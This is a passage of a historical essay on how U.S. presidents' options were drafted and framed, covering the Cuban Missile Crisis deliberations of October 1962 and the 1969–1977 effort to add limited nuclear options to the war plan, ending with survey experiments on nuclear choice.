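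He did not list doing nothing as an option. He addressed it only in his premises, which recorded a general agreement that the missiles did not significantly alter the balance of power but that the United States still could not tolerate them. The CIA director, John McCone, made a different list on the same day. His *Memorandum for Discussion* and the papers that followed it (McCone, 1962) named three principal courses. The first was to "do nothing and live with the situation", as Western Europe had lived under Soviet missiles for years. The others were an all-out blockade and military action at four levels of intensity. But McCone's record of what the group agreed to study next left out doing nothing and included only items that involved a warning, a strike or a blockade.

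The State Department wrote separate papers on the leading options. Its document catalogue, *October 1962*, includes ten pages on a limited strike, six on a blockade and nine on an invasion. Officials also developed different versions of the blockade. On 17 October, Gilpatric favored protests to Castro and Khrushchev, followed by a declaration of war and then a blockade, according to his handwritten notes in the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012). A day later he was also working on a version without the declaration of war. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, argued for declaring war and blockading the island, with an attack only if Castro and Khrushchev refused to remove the missiles.

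On 18 October analysts reported what looked like two sites for longer-range missiles. McNamara told McCone early that morning that this demanded more prompt and decisive action. In the meeting that followed, he seemed to reconsider, saying that a strike would kill several hundred Soviet citizens and that the United States could not control the retaliation, in Berlin or elsewhere. By McCone's account, this talk of the "price" of a strike led to the long discussion of a blockade. Kennedy ended the meeting by asking for two groups, one to study a slow course that began with a blockade and the other a fast course built on a strike "of substantial proportions". Neither group had the job of developing an invasion, diplomacy alone or a small strike.

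### 19 October: what the Joint Chiefs recommended

By the next morning Kennedy and most of his advisers were leaning towards a blockade, and Taylor told the other chiefs so before they went to the White House. The chiefs agreed to recommend a massive surprise air strike but disagreed about an invasion, which Taylor resisted. The transcript of the meeting is in Naftali and Zelikow's *The Presidential Recordings* (2001).

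Kennedy told the Joint Chiefs that he saw no satisfactory choice, and he began with the risk to Berlin. If he attacked Cuba, he expected the Soviets to take Berlin by force, leaving him no alternative but to fire nuclear weapons, "which is a hell of an alternative". If he blockaded Cuba, they might blockade Berlin and say that he had started it.

Taylor described a single program: a surprise attack on the missiles and other offensive weapons, surveillance to check the results, and a blockade to keep out replacements. The chiefs' proposal thus included a blockade, but only after the bombing. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force rejected a blockade as a first step, calling the idea "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". He predicted that the missiles would be hidden in the woods, that Cuban-based aircraft would attack, and that the country would drift into war on unfavorable terms.

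Admiral George Anderson, head of the Navy, would have had to run the blockade. He said the Navy could do it, and that stopping all ships would be easier than searching neutral ones for weapons. But a blockade would not affect the equipment already in Cuba and would give the Soviets time to assemble it. General Earle Wheeler of the Army called a combined strike, blockade and invasion the lowest-risk course. General Shoup of the Marines asked how the public could reconcile an attack on Cuba with years of living under a much larger threat from the Soviet Union, but he still concluded that removing the missiles would take a sizable force.

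Kennedy tried once more to separate the options, suggesting that the Soviets would react differently to a strike on the missiles, a strike on the aircraft as well, and an invasion. LeMay replied that attackers would have to destroy the aircraft, radar and communications too, "the whole works". None of the chiefs offered to plan the smaller attack. They said they could strike on Sunday, 21 October, but preferred Tuesday, and that an invasion could begin a week after the strike. After Kennedy left, Shoup complained about doing the job "piecemeal" and attacking the missiles alone, and LeMay agreed.

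McNamara asked the chiefs to split their staff work between the blockade and the strike. Kennedy left for a campaign trip after asking his brother Robert to "pull the group together" and Bundy to keep the air strike open. Bundy had opposed any action until the previous night because of Berlin, but after a sleepless night he favored a surprise strike. At a meeting at the State Department, Dillon, McCone, Taylor and Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, sided with him, but McNamara did not. Robert Kennedy said that a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor was "not in our traditions". Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, suggested that working groups refine the two courses.

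### 20 to 22 October: rival papers and a combined decision

The air strike group proposed a surprise conventional attack on the medium-range missiles, antiaircraft missiles, high-performance aircraft and nuclear storage sites, followed by a blockade. The group wrote in the State Department's *Paper, October 20* that even the people who had first proposed striking only the missile sites no longer recommended it, because too many aircraft would survive. It argued that the buildup should be hit "as a whole complex, or not at all". Its members disagreed about whether to warn Khrushchev. Some thought he could turn any notice against the United States, while others wanted to give him 6 or 24 hours so that the world would not regard Washington as a reckless aggressor.

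Kennedy returned to Washington and received both papers that afternoon. According to the minutes of the meeting (National Security Council, 1962), McNamara argued for the blockade but acknowledged that it would be slow, would cause serious political trouble at home and might make the United States look weaker. In its favor, he said it would cause the least trouble with allies, avoid a surprise attack and reduce the danger of escalation to general war. Bundy handed over the air strike paper, and Taylor argued that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles before the Soviets camouflaged them.

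Robert Kennedy then proposed combining the papers. The United States would begin with a blockade and attack if work on the missiles continued. Dillon and McCone wanted a limit of 72 hours. The president approved the blockade and preparations for a strike by Monday or Tuesday, but told the planners to target only missiles and missile sites. He repeated that the United States could live with Soviet bombers in Cuba. Taylor asked again to include the aircraft, without success. Rusk suggested calling the blockade a "quarantine".

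The next day General Walter Sweeney, who commanded the Air Force's tactical aircraft, briefed Kennedy on the air strike. On 22 October, a few hours before the broadcast, Rusk read out a message from the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1962), Rusk found it comforting that Macmillan had not thought of anything the Americans had missed.

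### Fifty sorties or eight hundred

The small and large strikes had different purposes. In the State Department's *Standing Committee Paper*, officials described a single attack of 50 sorties on the known missile site, aimed at the missiles, launchers, warheads and suspected warhead stores. It would last minutes, and they thought the world would accept it as proportionate. Bundy had made a similar case on the first evening, saying that the punishment would fit the crime. Kennedy had added that an attack on all the aircraft would leave little argument against going on to invade.

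Taylor and the commanders thought the limits of a small strike made it dangerous. It would use up surprise and leave fighters, and perhaps bombers, that could reach Florida, where American defenses against low-flying aircraft were weak. If the Soviets were willing to put nuclear warheads on missiles, they might also arm aircraft with them. On 16 October the commanders told Kennedy, through Taylor, that they would rather take no military action than make the limited strike.

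Officials gave very different figures for the air strike:

| Date | Who gave the figure | Targets | Sorties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | McNamara | Missile sites | Probably several hundred |
| 16 October, later in the meeting | McNamara | Missiles, launchers and a possible warhead store | At least 50 to 100 |
| 16 October | McNamara, for the Joint Chiefs | Missiles, fighters, airfields, radar and antiaircraft sites | Possibly 700 to 1,000 a day for five days |
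| 17 October | Sorensen | Missile complex | 50 |
| 17 October | Sorensen | All Cuban air power as well | Up to 200 in one day |
| 20 October | McNamara, for the Joint Chiefs | Missiles, fighters and bombers | 800 |
| 21 October | Sweeney | Missile launchers and nearby air defenses | About 350 |

McNamara's first two figures, "several hundred" and then "50 to 100", came from the same meeting and described nearly the same attack. Kennedy could not have known from them how large his first option was. The planners did not know either, because they were still waiting for photographs.

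The strike grew partly because the Soviets had more missiles and partly because the officers wanted more certainty and protection for their pilots. On 16 October McNamara counted 16 launchers. By 21 October, according to his notes of Sweeney's briefing, the planners counted 32 to 36. Sweeney assigned about 250 sorties to the launchers, or roughly seven each, compared with about three each in the 50-sortie version. He assigned about 100 more to nearby antiaircraft sites and fighter bases. Even a strike that followed Kennedy's instructions was now seven times the size of the one in the State Department's paper.

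The existing military plan was larger still. Unger (1962), a major general on the Joint Staff, described an air strike with 450 to 500 aircraft. If a president had ordered the strike, commanders would also have begun preparing for an invasion of Cuba by alerting the forces assigned to it.

### Allison's argument and the later evidence

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, made this air strike a famous example of how an organization can limit a leader's choice, first in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) and then in the book *Essence of Decision* (1971). At first, most of ExComm, including Kennedy, wanted a "surgical" air strike that would remove the missiles and little else. They left the details to the Air Force, whose planners started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba. To make sure the strike would succeed, the planners added airfields,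 storage depots and the guns facing the American naval base at Guantánamo to the targets.

American manuals classified the missiles as mobile, so the planners assumed that they needed extensive bombing to hit them. ExComm's members were bewildered by the size of the resulting plan and turned to the blockade. In the second week, Allison wrote, specialists established that crews would need about six days to move the missiles and set them up again. Planners then worked out a surgical strike in detail, and it became a real option. If he was right, Kennedy rejected an air strike in the first week largely because of how one organization had defined it.

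The recordings, which Allison did not have, confirm much of this. On the first evening, McNamara told Kennedy that nobody had yet prepared a plan limited to the missiles and warhead stores, and promised one because Kennedy had "indicated some interest". On 19 October, LeMay said that the Air Force had had its plan "for some time", while McNamara reminded the chiefs that they had discussed the air strike with the president only "in very general terms". LeMay had predicted that the medium-range missiles would disappear into dense woods. Naftali and Zelikow note that the missiles and their equipment were far too large for that, and that officials took several more days to realize it.

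Other evidence counts against him. The small strike did get attention in the first week. State Department officials wrote a paper about it, Rusk spoke for it on 17 October, and Kennedy brought it up repeatedly. All the chiefs and the commanders opposed it, not just the Air Force, and they included the Army general who chaired the meetings.

Mobility seems to have mattered less than Allison thought, at least to the size of the attack. On 16 October Taylor used it mainly to argue against giving any warning, since crews could hide the missiles before the American bombers arrived. He wanted a larger strike chiefly because of the Soviet aircraft in Cuba, and Bundy's group gave the same reason on 20 October. A correct entry in the manual would have eased LeMay's fear that the missiles would be hidden in the woods, but it would not have protected Florida from a surviving Soviet bomber.

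Redefining the strike also could not make it certain to destroy every missile. Taylor told Kennedy on the first evening that even repeated attacks would "never get it all". On 19 October LeMay told Kennedy that he could guarantee hitting the missiles, but the next day McNamara thought that an air strike would destroy two-thirds of them at best. Allison wrote that at the Sunday briefing Sweeney would promise no more than 90 per cent effectiveness, an estimate Allison considered false. McNamara's notes attribute the 90 per cent figure to Taylor, who applied it only to the missiles that the Americans had found. Kennedy had good reason to hesitate over a strike of any size, because one surviving missile might have destroyed a city. McCone admitted that nobody knew for certain whether the warheads had arrived.

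### Yes-or-no decisions, and a president who steered

Paul Anderson questioned whether ExComm had chosen from a list. In *Decision Making by Objection and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1983), he examined the archival records of the meetings and found mostly a sequence of yes-or-no decisions about actions that did not compete with one another. In his account, someone proposes an action and the others look for bad consequences. If an objection is serious, they drop or change the proposal, and the objection may reveal a goal that nobody had stated. The participants try harder to avoid failure than to find the best course.

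On 16 October Bundy asked Kennedy to approve a list of sabotage operations. Kennedy held back the sea mines, which might have hit neutral ships, and the rest went ahead. On 20 October he refused to surrender the Guantánamo base and agreed to put off low-level reconnaissance flights. When Ball wanted the blockade to stop fuel, Rusk objected that this would blur the difference between removing the missiles and overthrowing Castro. Kennedy postponed the decision on fuel, but the discussion had settled the blockade's purpose.

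But the main decision looked more like a choice between alternatives. Kennedy had asked for two rival courses, their drafters set out the advantages and drawbacks, and he compared them at one meeting. The list also changed while he was using it, a situation that experimenters have since studied. Anderson's account works well for the many smaller decisions and for how the blockade and the strike became successive steps, but it doesn't explain why those two courses reached the final meeting and others did not.

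Some of that was due to Kennedy. Stephen Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) objected to Allison's approach on the grounds that presidents choose the people who run the organizations and decide whose advice to hear. The recordings support Krasner. When General Taylor opposed the small strike on 16 October, Kennedy told him, "Let's not let the Chiefs knock us out on this one." Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, argues from the tapes in *Averting "The Final Failure"* (2003) that Kennedy repeatedly held back advisers who wanted to escalate.

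Some historians go further and argue that Kennedy had chosen the blockade by the night of 18 October and used the later meetings to build agreement. Taylor's report to the chiefs the next morning and Kennedy's defense of the blockade in front of them support this view. Kennedy was not certain, though. He asked Bundy to keep the air strike open as an option, and a senior State Department official remembered that the consensus "came unstuck" that Friday. An earlier date is hard to support, since on 16 October Kennedy had talked almost entirely about air strikes.

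### The missile trade of 27 October

The United States had its own medium-range missiles, called Jupiters, in Turkey and Italy. On 17 October Sorensen listed an offer to withdraw the ones in Turkey, but only as a possible summit topic in one possible letter to Khrushchev. On 18 October Gilpatric imagined the blockade ending in an agreement to dismantle the missiles in both Turkey and Cuba, and McNamara said the United States would have to give up at least the Jupiters. Stevenson wanted to offer them at once. On 20 October Kennedy decided to discuss them only if the Soviets raised them.

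Khrushchev had privately suggested withdrawing his missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, but on 27 October he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy told ExComm that many people would regard this as a fair trade. Most of his advisers objected that Turkey and the other NATO allies would think Washington had sold their security for its own. On the same day a Soviet crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba, and Taylor presented the chiefs' recommendation for air strikes and an invasion. "Well, I'm surprised!" Robert Kennedy teased. The first part of the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* suggests that the president found the chiefs' proposal irrelevant because he was thinking through a settlement.

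That evening Kennedy took about eight advisers into the Oval Office. Bundy described the meeting in *Danger and Survival* (1988). Rusk proposed that Robert Kennedy tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that there could be no public bargain over the Jupiter missiles in Turkey but that the president intended to remove them once the crisis was over. Everyone agreed to this and to telling nobody else. Johnson, McCone, Dillon and Taylor were not in the room. Robert Kennedy saw Dobrynin that night, and Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of the Soviet missiles from Cuba the next morning. The Jupiters left Turkey by the following April.

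The strongest objection to a trade was how the allies would react, and keeping it secret meant they could not react. A wider discussion might have made the private trade impossible. But the secrecy also meant that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of the CIA had no chance to criticize a decision on which the peace might depend. Sorensen admitted in 1989 that he had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir to hide the explicit bargain, so for two decades readers had an incomplete picture of Kennedy's options.

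Historians disagree about how much the trade mattered. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet records for *"One Hell of a Gamble"* (1997), concluded that Khrushchev had decided to withdraw before he received Dobrynin's report. If so, the offer made his retreat easier but did not cause it.

### How much the authors decided

The blockade is the clearest case of advisers succeeding with an option they proposed. The military already had a plan for one, with 24 to 36 destroyers, according to Unger, but the chiefs wanted it only after an attack. McNamara and Gilpatric made it a first step that could stand on its own. Someone else would probably have proposed it without them, since Thompson and others soon argued for something similar. But putting it on the list on the first evening left four days to improve it before Kennedy decided.

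Allison's claim holds in a weaker form. The chiefs' definition of the air strike did not bind Kennedy, who rejected their target list and could order a different one. But they could decline to develop the smaller attack he wanted, and he depended on them and on McNamara to estimate what would survive it. Their estimates of its success ranged from two-thirds to a guarantee, and he had no independent way to find out whether it would work.

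The drafters' influence is hardest to judge for the option of accepting the missiles. McNamara told the group on 16 October that the missiles did not change the strategic balance at all, and Bundy opposed action until the night of 18 October. Yet the State Department's catalogue for those days has no separate paper on doing nothing, though it has them for a strike, a blockade and an invasion. Kennedy was as responsible for this as his staff. On the first evening he said of his public warnings in September, "Last month I should have said that we don't care". Having promised to act, he expected inaction to increase the danger, especially in Berlin.

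On 22 October, hours before the blockade became public, Kennedy told the National Security Council that a message that day from Macmillan, the British prime minister, contained the best argument for taking no action. He said he now needed strong arguments for the action he had chosen.

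## The search for limited nuclear options, 1969–1977

When Richard Nixon became president, the war plan still had the structure that McNamara's staff had given it. On 27 January 1969, a week after his inauguration, he heard a briefing at the Pentagon on SIOP-4, the latest version. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, who had argued for limited nuclear war in a 1957 book, also attended. Burr, in *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War*, quotes a White House staff member who found Nixon "appalled".

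Both men wanted limited nuclear options, meaning strikes that were far smaller than the full war plan and left room for the war to stop. Nixon did not sign a directive calling for them until January 1974. The next version of the plan, finished two years later, still consisted mainly of large attacks.

Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, lists the plan's five options as they stood in 1971:

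| When the United States would attack | Targets | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an expected Soviet attack | Nuclear forces and command centers outside cities | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Before an expected Soviet attack | Those, plus conventional forces outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Before an expected Soviet attack | Those, plus nuclear forces and industry in cities | 4,200 | 6,500 |
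| In retaliation | All of the above | 4,000 | 6,400 |
| In retaliation | Nuclear and conventional forces outside cities | 3,200 | 2,100 |

A president could leave out whole countries, as in SIOP-63, and could also spare the command centers in Moscow. But these five options do not include the earlier plan's option of answering an attack by striking only nuclear forces. Lemnitzer had doubted anyone would execute that option. White House staff estimated in early 1969 that American forces could still kill about 90 million Soviet citizens, 40 per cent of the population, after a Soviet first strike. That May, Nixon took part in a war exercise aboard the airborne command post. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that the president worried about "the lightly tossed about millions of deaths".

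### Four years of studies

Kissinger raised the idea of "smaller packages" of nuclear weapons at a National Security Council meeting in February 1969. He mainly wanted to be able to use a few nuclear strikes, in a confrontation that had already turned violent, to signal to Soviet leaders how close all-out war had come. He asked the Pentagon to study such an option.

The Joint Chiefs answered that the existing plan was fine and that changing it would weaken it. When Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, forwarded their report, Kissinger wrote "What does this mean?" on the covering memorandum. According to Burr's summary, the Chiefs began, as Lemnitzer had in 1961, with the danger of carrying out only part of the plan. If American missiles hit a few Soviet bases, the Soviets might launch their other exposed forces before losing them, and the counterattack could destroy the American forces that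 the main plan needed. The Soviets would also go on higher alert, making any second American strike harder. And if Moscow learned that Washington was considering small strikes, it might fear the large ones less.

Some civilians were just as doubtful. In an interagency meeting, Ivan Selin of the Defense Department said that the Soviets were unlikely to make a discriminating attack. Kissinger wondered whether they would really answer a limited strike with an all-out attack. R. Jack Smith, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, thought they probably would, because "once nuclear weapons start landing, the response is likely to be irrational".

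In July 1969, Kissinger formally asked Laird for a study of how well American forces could deter and answer attacks that were "less than all-out". The request did not mention the SIOP or ask anyone to draft a smaller strike. The Pentagon's reply is still secret, but a later official history called its conclusions "gloomy". American commanders could carry out a preplanned attack, but the main command centers would not survive long enough, or work well enough, to run a limited nuclear war. This was a serious objection, because a president who orders one small strike needs working command centers to find out what it did, talk to the enemy and decide what to do next.

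Kissinger flew to Strategic Air Command's headquarters in March 1970 to learn more about the plan. General Bruce Holloway, who ran both the command and the targeting staff, reported that the briefings went well and that his officers had deliberately left out certain aspects of the SIOP. The same day, Kissinger told a State Department official that he doubted the "limited options" he had heard about, which seemed to involve an "enormous number of missiles".

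Nixon's support was uneven. In February 1970 he asked Congress whether a president should be left with only "the single option of ordering the mass destruction of enemy civilians". But when Kissinger complained to him that July about the "horror strategy" and suggested a study, Nixon showed little enthusiasm for ordering one. Without an order from him, Kissinger could ask for papers, but the Joint Chiefs did not have to change the plan. Analysts at the Air Force and RAND, a research organization that worked closely with it, had been studying selective strikes on their own, but they had no high-level support at the Pentagon.

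A White House committee that Kissinger chaired finished a long review in January 1972 that helped his case. Its staff concluded that American forces could not destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear arsenal, so even a very large strike on military targets would do little to protect the United States. They recommended considering limited strikes but also described the dangers at length.

### What the Foster panel proposed

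Laird set up his own review in early 1972 under John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, while Nixon was still calling for alternatives in his annual statements. The Pentagon also had a more practical reason to revise its targeting. It was fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a separate target, as a hedge against Soviet missile defenses. A treaty was about to restrict those defenses, so the Pentagon would need other targets for thousands of warheads.

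Foster's panel worked out its main ideas by mid-1972, and Laird wanted the White House to approve them before he left office. Philip Odeen of Kissinger's staff liked the approach but told Kissinger in January 1973 that the analysis of limited and regional options lacked detail. The following month the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 169* (1973) ordered an interagency review of every kind of nuclear force. Foster chaired that review too, and later writers often call both groups the "Foster panel".

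The second group reported in June 1973. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, the smallest option in recent versions of the SIOP used 2,500 warheads. The group proposed four classes of attack instead:

- **Major Attack Options** were close to the existing plan, except that planners would treat the Soviet Union and China separately.
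- **Selected Attack Options** were parts of a major attack that a president could order on their own, such as strikes on one region or one type of military target.
- **Limited Nuclear Options** were for situations that nobody had foreseen. They would usually be smaller, and staffs could write them in advance or during a crisis.
- **Regional Nuclear Options** would use weapons already in a theater, such as Europe, against the forces attacking there. Local commanders would fill in most of the details shortly before a strike.

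The group called the purpose of the smaller classes "control of escalation". It assumed that each side has limits to what it wants and to the losses it will accept. A small strike would deny the enemy a local gain and show that continuing would bring losses greater than the gain was worth, while a much larger force stayed in reserve. American weapons would avoid the enemy's national command centers, so that its leaders could see that the attack was small, restrain their own forces and negotiate. The group acknowledged that this would fail against an enemy who would suffer any loss or had no way to pause and think.

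Foster's group tried to start from specific conflicts in which limited strikes might make sense, "rather than to develop an undirected menu of options". It then checked its proposals against case studies, including some in which the United States used nuclear weapons first, and concluded that nuclear weapons could be the most appropriate military force in some situations. The cases were a fairly weak test because they came from the same review that had proposed the options. The method still improved on SIOP-62, whose options had differed mainly in how many weapons were ready.

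### "He won't do it"

Kissinger chaired a meeting on the proposals on 9 August 1973 that showed how little had reached the president. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of Verification Panel Meeting*, Kissinger complained that four years of discussion had produced no conclusions, "probably by JCS design". Vice Admiral John Weinel, who represented the Joint Chiefs, replied that Kissinger was giving them too much credit.

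Nixon had received one SIOP briefing, three or four years earlier. "If that's all there is, he won't do it", Kissinger said. Theater commanders had contingency plans for limited use of nuclear weapons, but nobody had shown them to Nixon, the only person who could order them. Brigadier General Jasper Welch of the Defense Department thought it a shame that Nixon had never heard about them.

Welch described an analysis of selected attacks that covered the number of targets, the weapons and the risks. Kissinger, who had spent four years seeking options to show Nixon, asked whether the president could order any of these attacks. Weinel explained that they belonged to a new national policy that Nixon had not approved, so the chiefs could not yet change anything. Welch said that his colleagues had been reluctant to bring options forward until they knew they were "on the mark". General John Meyer,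 who by then ran Strategic Air Command, had similarly told a visiting official in April that designing limited options would require a presidential directive.

Kissinger often blamed the military for all of this, but he admitted at the meeting that the White House had been too focused on Vietnam to get into the subject. He told the chiefs to start planning as if Nixon had already signed.

The participants also disagreed about how much a president could absorb. William Porter of the State Department wanted fewer options, with enough detail for Nixon to understand them. Kissinger wanted Nixon to have a feeling, before any crisis, for the decisions he would face. Unredacted (2015) has posted notes that seem to record Kissinger's view, a year earlier, that a president should spend about two days after inauguration working through the options and their consequences in plausible scenarios, until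 he understood them "in his bones".

### The directive and the first drafts

A war in the Middle East, the Watergate scandal and arguments over side issues delayed the directive for several more months. In *Nuclear Policy*, the memorandum he sent with the draft in January 1974, Kissinger told Nixon that no president had given guidance on how to plan for nuclear conflict and that the Joint Chiefs had developed the only options at the national level. This omitted Eisenhower's 1960 decision to strike both military targets and cities, but it fairly described how planners had worked since then. Kissinger asked for authority to sign the directive himself. Nixon circled the words "me to sign" and wrote "RN will sign".

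Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 on 17 January 1974. It called for a wide range of limited options that would show an enemy both determination and restraint, to end a war early and at the lowest feasible level of conflict. It kept the larger attacks in case escalation could not be controlled, but directed planners to aim them at whatever the Soviet Union would need to recover as a major power. The first limited options were due within three months, and Nixon would then review the available and proposed options every quarter.

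In April, James Schlesinger, who had become defense secretary the previous summer, issued detailed instructions to the planners. The instructions specified what major and selected attacks had to achieve, including moderate damage to about 70 per cent of the industry that supported the enemy's war effort. For some targets, they required at least a 90 per cent expectation of destruction. But they covered limited options only in general terms. Burr suggests that plausible ones were hard to invent.

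Kissinger found many of the options in the first drafts "too timid", according to a 1974 Pentagon record quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option*. He thought a strike had to have a decisive military effect to persuade the enemy to stop, and that after a mild one the enemy would probably "persevere, or respond tit for tat, or both". The Federation concludes that Kissinger at first needed persuading about limited strikes. That is hard to reconcile with his requests since 1969, and he more likely objected to these particular drafts.

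By mid-1975 he had nearly given up. He told a group of arms control experts that he had been asking for a war plan for years and that the military "can't do it". In his view, all they had given Omaha was "some theoretical planning capability". Some nuclear planners had stalled, and even questioned whether civilians should help choose targets. SIOP-5, which took effect in early 1976, consisted mainly of large attacks. Much smaller options, of between 2 and 120 weapons by Burr's account, entered the plans in later years.

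### What the Carter administration found

In the spring of 1977, President Carter asked his defense secretary, Harold Brown, how the United States would fight a limited nuclear war and what its limited options were for. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, sent him Brown's answers that September with a covering note, *Secretary Brown's Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine*. Brzezinski wrote that the options and the SIOP would reflect a president's preferences only through "repeated interaction" between the president and the planners. Nixon's directive had called for exercises to provide this interaction, but they "never took place".

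In the meantime, according to Brown's report, regional and strategic commanders had written the options and the Joint Chiefs had approved them. These officers had well-understood measures of military effect, such as the damage to an airfield or a column of tanks, and their options were mostly useful for defending territory. They had no comparable way to judge how a strike would affect an enemy leader's willingness to continue, though the options were meant to reduce it. Brown's staff thought the factors involved were "extremely subjective" and might not become clear until a crisis had begun.

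The Joint Chiefs, who had opposed small strikes in 1969, now recommended keeping the policy. Kissinger had wanted limited options for sending signals, but the chiefs described them as support for military campaigns, "complementing rather than substituting for conventional forces", a role that fit the kind of war they already knew how to plan.

Brown recommended that Carter, with the National Security Council's advice, define political objectives that the chiefs could use when writing limited options. The military already had dedicated staffs and procedures for quickly writing options for situations that nobody could plan for in detail. But according to the report, no one had an acceptable concept of how these staffs, the president and his advisers would work together as events unfolded. Two series of war simulations, set in the Middle East and northeast Asia, had familiarized senior officials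 with the problem but had not solved it.

The targets for large attacks had changed very little. Analysts found that the first SIOP written under the 1974 directive would kill only about 2 per cent fewer Soviet citizens than the previous plan, because the political, economic and military institutions on the new list were mostly in populated areas. The estimate ignored Soviet civil defense and covered only the main war plan, not the small strikes.

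Brzezinski considered the procedure for fighting a limited nuclear war unrealistic because the Soviets said they would attack command centers at the start. Carter wrote "do so soon" next to a proposal that he hear the chiefs' briefing on limited options, and "ok" next to a proposal that he visit the planners in Omaha.

### Would smaller options make nuclear war less likely?

Schlesinger made the public case for the policy in January 1974 and again in his annual report that March. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (2006) reprints the central passages. Schlesinger began with the fact that the two superpowers could now destroy each other. Kissinger had told Nixon that this would be true even if the United States struck first, and few people in the government disputed it.

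The next step in the argument was that no president would order a massive attack in reply to a small one. Schlesinger wrote that officials themselves doubted they would carry out such a threat after a limited attack on military targets. Kissinger's remark that Nixon "won't do it" supports this, although Kissinger was trying to get a new policy approved at the time. A president with only the SIOP would therefore have to choose between "suicide or surrender", a phrase Schlesinger traced to Kennedy.

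Schlesinger then argued that the Soviets could work this out too, and might be tempted to make a limited attack. *James Schlesinger's Lifelong Creed of Public Service and the Schlesinger Doctrine* (Payne, 2019) quotes his later judgment that the credibility of threatening a massive response to such an attack was "close to zero". This is the weakest step in the argument, because an opponent doesn't need to be sure that a president would order the SIOP. Even a small chance of losing 90 million people may be enough to deter him. Smith of the CIA had called a limited Soviet missile attack on the United States the "least likely contingency". Schlesinger's argument was stronger for Europe, where allies had reason to ask whether a president would risk American cities for theirs.

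Finally, he argued that an enemy would believe in a response that a president might really order, which could be a strike with what he called a "handful" of weapons before a Senate committee. In his view, an enemy that knew the United States had such options would be discouraged from launching a limited attack, and if it attacked anyway, the war might still stop early. He concluded that selective options "do not invite nuclear war; they discourage it".

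Critics objected mainly to this last step, because a small strike that is easier to threaten is also easier to order. The White House review of January 1972, which favored limited options, had warned that they could be "more tempting" to use in a crisis. Later survey experiments have found that people are more willing to support a nuclear strike when it is milder. In December 1973, Winston Lord, who directed the State Department's planning staff and was close to Kissinger, sent him a paper arguing that the proposals came "very close to regarding the use of nuclear weapons as routine". Lord's staff did not object to flexibility, but they worried that a long list of limited options would make officials overconfident that nuclear escalation could solve many different problems.

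Critics fear that a president would be more willing to use a small nuclear option than a large one. Supporters cannot fully deny this, because their case for deterrence depends on it. The policy's value depends on whether the options prevent more attacks than they turn into nuclear wars, and nobody has a good way to measure that. Payne credits the policy with helping to bring about the Cold War's peaceful end. But nuclear deterrence had also held in the decade before 1974, while the smallest option in the SIOP used thousands of weapons.

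Schlesinger's choice between suicide and surrender also left out conventional defense, blockade and negotiation. Kennedy had used a blockade and a private bargain in 1962. Kaysen had compared his raid mainly with SIOP-62, but a president should also compare a small nuclear strike with non-nuclear responses. Foster's group said that smaller strikes should work together with diplomacy and conventional forces, and it noted that allies might do less to improve their conventional forces if they thought American strategy relied more heavily on nuclear ones.

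The other main objection was that an attacker cannot control how its attack will look to the other side. William Colby, the CIA's director, told Kissinger in August 1973 that the Soviets wanted to strike first, and on a large scale, at the first sign that the United States was using nuclear weapons. Kissinger thought they would "be looking for excuses not to escalate". Colby replied that they could escalate through a misunderstanding. He wanted Washington to tell them in advance that it had limited options, so they would be less likely to react automatically.

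The intelligence was too thin to settle the argument. The 1973 review cited Warsaw Pact planning documents and Soviet exercises that suggested Moscow might be preparing for limited nuclear war, despite its public position. A CIA report in August 1974 judged that the Soviets would probably develop some ability to fight that way in Europe or against China, but were less likely to adopt the idea for strikes between the superpowers' homelands. This evidence gives some support to limited options within a region, but much less to the idea that Moscow would accept a few explosions on Soviet territory as a signal.

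Supporters' best reply is that not having a plan doesn't prevent a crisis. If an enemy used one nuclear weapon against an ally, a president without small options could do nothing, improvise or order the SIOP, and improvising might be the most dangerous of these. Brown's staff accepted in 1977 that nobody could be confident of controlling escalation, but argued that the stakes justified some attempt, even if it was unlikely to succeed, while there was no clearly better approach. Payne and Costlow (2023), in *Back to the Future*, point out that every later administration has kept the basic framework. This shows that presidents of both parties have wanted the options, but not that the options would work.

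Lord also objected that if the Soviets accepted the American idea of limited war, they might do better than the United States in a "tit-for-tat nuclear game", and Washington would become easier to exploit. Kissinger wrote on the paper that it was good but that he disagreed with much of it. A year later, in 1974, he made a similar complaint, warning that a mild strike would bring a tit-for-tat reply, but he proposed a strike with a more decisive military effect. Meyer, whose staff in Omaha would have helped to plan such an attack, doubted that the Soviets would recognize anything "exceeding a few missiles" as limited, particularly in a crisis.

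## Experiments that change the list of nuclear options

In the 1970s, critics of limited nuclear options feared that a president would order a small strike more readily than a large one. Historians can't test this from the archives, because each president faced one list and nobody knows what he would have chosen from another. Experimenters can describe the same crisis to thousands of people, change the list that some of them see, and compare the groups' choices.

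In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues (2026) varied the nuclear options they gave 2,957 American adults in an imaginary war with Iran. People who had first considered a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million civilians became much more willing to use nuclear weapons once a strike that would kill 100,000 was added to the list. Adding the larger strike to a list that already had the smaller one hardly changed total support for nuclear use. One of the co-authors, Daniel Post, is a former strike adviser at Strategic Command who wants presidents to consult more widely.

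### A ground war or a bomb

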